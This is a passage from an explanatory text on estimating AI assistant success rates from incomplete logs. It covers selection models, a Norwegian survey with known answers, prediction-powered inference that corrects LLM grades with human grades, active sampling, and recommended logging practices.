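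For example, let the outcome be a satisfaction score that averages 3.0 among the 16% who rate without a request and 3.2 among the 33% who rate with one. M(e) is 1.52 in the first group and 1.10 in the second. Extending the line to M(e) = 0 gives an overall average of about 3.7, higher than either recorded average. The model thus uses the difference between 16% and 33% to predict the outcomes of the other 67%, and the bell curve determines the shape of that prediction. (For outcomes that are only success or failure, analysts use a related probit model, which gives the 0.84 in the table.)

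### A survey with known answers

Analysts can rarely check such predictions, but Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) could in *Selection in Surveys*. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about work during the first covid-19 lockdown, most of them online. Some, chosen at random, were offered a chance of between 1% and 10% to win a prepaid card worth about $110. The researchers could use government records to look up the employment of everyone invited, including people who never responded.

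Participation rose from 45.7% with no reward to 47.5% with a low chance of winning and 51.6% with a high chance. But the higher reward made the bias worse. In the whole population, 57% had a job before the lockdown, compared with 63% of the unpaid participants and 68% of those offered the highest rewards. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status didn't remove the bias, and for some outcomes it increased it.

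The rewards did reveal the problem without the government records. In the survey answers, 7.5% of unpaid participants had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the highest rewards. Correcting the problem was much harder, as the estimates of employment before the lockdown show:

| Method | Estimated employment |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Bounds using the random rewards | 34% to 83% |
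| Selection model, linear | 77% |
| Selection model, Heckman's bell curve | 83% |
| Government records | 57% |

Both selection models did worse than the plain average of the participants. Dutz and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of nonresponse. Some people saw the invitation and declined, and those who joined because of a reward were unusually likely to have jobs. Others never saw it, and people who joined only after a late reminder were less likely to have jobs than those who joined early. The models used the people who responded to rewards to predict outcomes for both groups.

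The researchers then built a model that treats the two groups separately and uses the reminders as well as the rewards. Under fairly flexible assumptions, its bounds contained the true value for five of six outcomes. A more restrictive version put average monthly earnings before the lockdown at $4,171 to $4,376, when the true figure was $3,096. The model requires an estimate of how many people never saw the invitation, which the researchers set at 40% on the advice of Statistics Norway's survey staff. They developed the model after seeing how the simpler ones failed on the same data, so it still needs to be tested on a new survey.

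An assistant's rating request could have the same problem, since some users ignore it and others close the window before it appears. A developer choosing between the two methods should therefore use randomised requests mainly to detect selective recording, and follow up a random sample of the missing outcomes to correct for it.

### Grading a sample of transcripts

The transcript of a session usually survives even if the user leaves no feedback. The developer can select transcripts at random and pay people to judge whether each session succeeded. The developer then knows the probability that each session is graded, so weighting these grades requires no assumption about users. With 400 transcripts drawn from all 10,000 sessions and a true success rate of 0.70, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.023.

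A language model can grade all 10,000 transcripts cheaply, but its grades may be wrong. Suppose it passes 95% of the sessions that people would pass and 40% of those they would fail. Its average grade is 0.785, which is 0.085 too high, and grading more transcripts wouldn't help. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human grades to correct the model's. Let g be the model's grade, H the human grade, F an indicator of whether a person graded the transcript, and p the probability of drawing it. A version that allows p to vary is

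V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i { λ·g_i + (F_i/p_i) · (H_i − λ·g_i) }

With λ = 1, the estimate is the model's average grade, 0.785, plus the average difference between human and model grades, −0.085, which gives 0.70. This is the doubly robust estimator. Because the recording probability p is known, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model's grades are. For a target policy, the developer multiplies each term in the sum by the policy weight.

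The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice makes it at least as precise as one from the human grades alone. In the example, λ = 1 reduces the standard error from 0.023 to 0.019, and the best value, 0.68, reduces it to 0.018. Matching that precision with human grades alone would take about 640 grades instead of 400. The gain is modest because the model often passes failed sessions.

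The guarantee depends on how cases are chosen for labelling. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes labels are missing completely at random, so it can be inconsistent if the chance of a label depends on the context. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem by giving more weight to labelled cases of kinds that are rarely labelled. This works when labelling depends only on logged variables.

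Using the users' own marks as the labels to save money is therefore a mistake. In the example, suppose users' marks match the grades human graders would give. Among the 1,600 marked sessions, the model's average grade is 0.64 and the users' is 0.44, so the correction is −0.20 and the estimate is 0.58. That is closer to 0.70 than the complete-case rate is, but still too low. Treating the model's grade as a shadow variable would give 0.70 here because the model's error rates are the same in marked and unmarked sessions, but a developer would have to assume that those rates are equal.

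The developer can also send people the transcripts on which the model is most likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès developed this method, called *active statistical inference*, in 2024. The sampling probability p should be roughly proportional to the typical size of the model's error. Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of one half of the sessions and 29% of the other. The developer would grade about 83 transcripts from the easy half and 317 from the hard half, which reduces the standard error by about 14% compared with an even split. Every transcript still needs some chance of selection, because the model may be wrong even when it is confident.

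*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives such rules for any pairing of a cheap grader with an expensive one, such as a small and a large language model. It finds that the benefit depends on how often the cheap grader errs, how much the expensive grades vary, and how unevenly the errors are spread. Choosing transcripts this way would not help if the cheap grader were equally unreliable on all of them.

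Recent work also covers sampling plans that change as grades arrive. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) is about ranking language models when earlier human votes influence which pair people compare next. Most earlier prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the votes.

### When the grade isn't the outcome

All these methods estimate the average human grade. If the developer wants to know something else, such as whether the code worked for the user, the estimate has an extra error equal to the average difference between the grade and that outcome.

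Suppose human graders, who can't run the code, approve 90% of sessions in which it worked and 30% of those in which it didn't. An assistant with a true success rate of 0.70 gets an average grade of 0.72, which is close, but one with a true rate of 0.50 gets 0.60, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. The order is still right because the graders have the same error rates for both assistants. If one assistant's long explanations made them more likely to approve its sessions, the order could reverse.

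The developer can measure the difference by finding the real outcome in a random subsample of the graded sessions, for example by running the code or asking the user. The estimator above can be reused, with the human grade as g and the real outcome as H. Comparing grades only with the marks that users volunteered would bring back the selection problem, unless the graders' error rates are the same in marked and unmarked sessions.

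### What the log has to store

A developer has to prepare for most of these analyses before the sessions, because the necessary probabilities and reasons are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| What to store | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| A row for every session, including failed ones | To know n and to be able to draw any session for follow-up |
| The context as the system saw it, and the action | To model outcomes and recording |
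| The probability of the chosen action, as used at the time | To calculate the policy weight |
| The outcome, its source and its date, with blanks stored as blanks | To keep failures, marks, grades and follow-ups separate |
| The probability of each request, draw or grading | To calculate the recording weight |
| The reason for each gap | To choose the right treatment for it |

The system should create a session's log row when the session starts. If it writes the row at the end, a crash can leave no record of the session or its outcome. When privacy rules require deleting a conversation but allow keeping an anonymous row without its text, keeping that row at least preserves the count of sessions.

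The log should record why each outcome is missing, with separate codes for cases where the system never asked for a rating, the request never appeared on the screen, or the user dismissed the request. Other codes should cover crashes, time limits, unreadable grades and withdrawn consent. The researchers in Norway had to guess how many people never saw the invitation, but software can usually record whether a request appeared.

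The developer should also store every session's place in the lottery, even if the session wasn't drawn, and run the lottery before unrated conversations expire.
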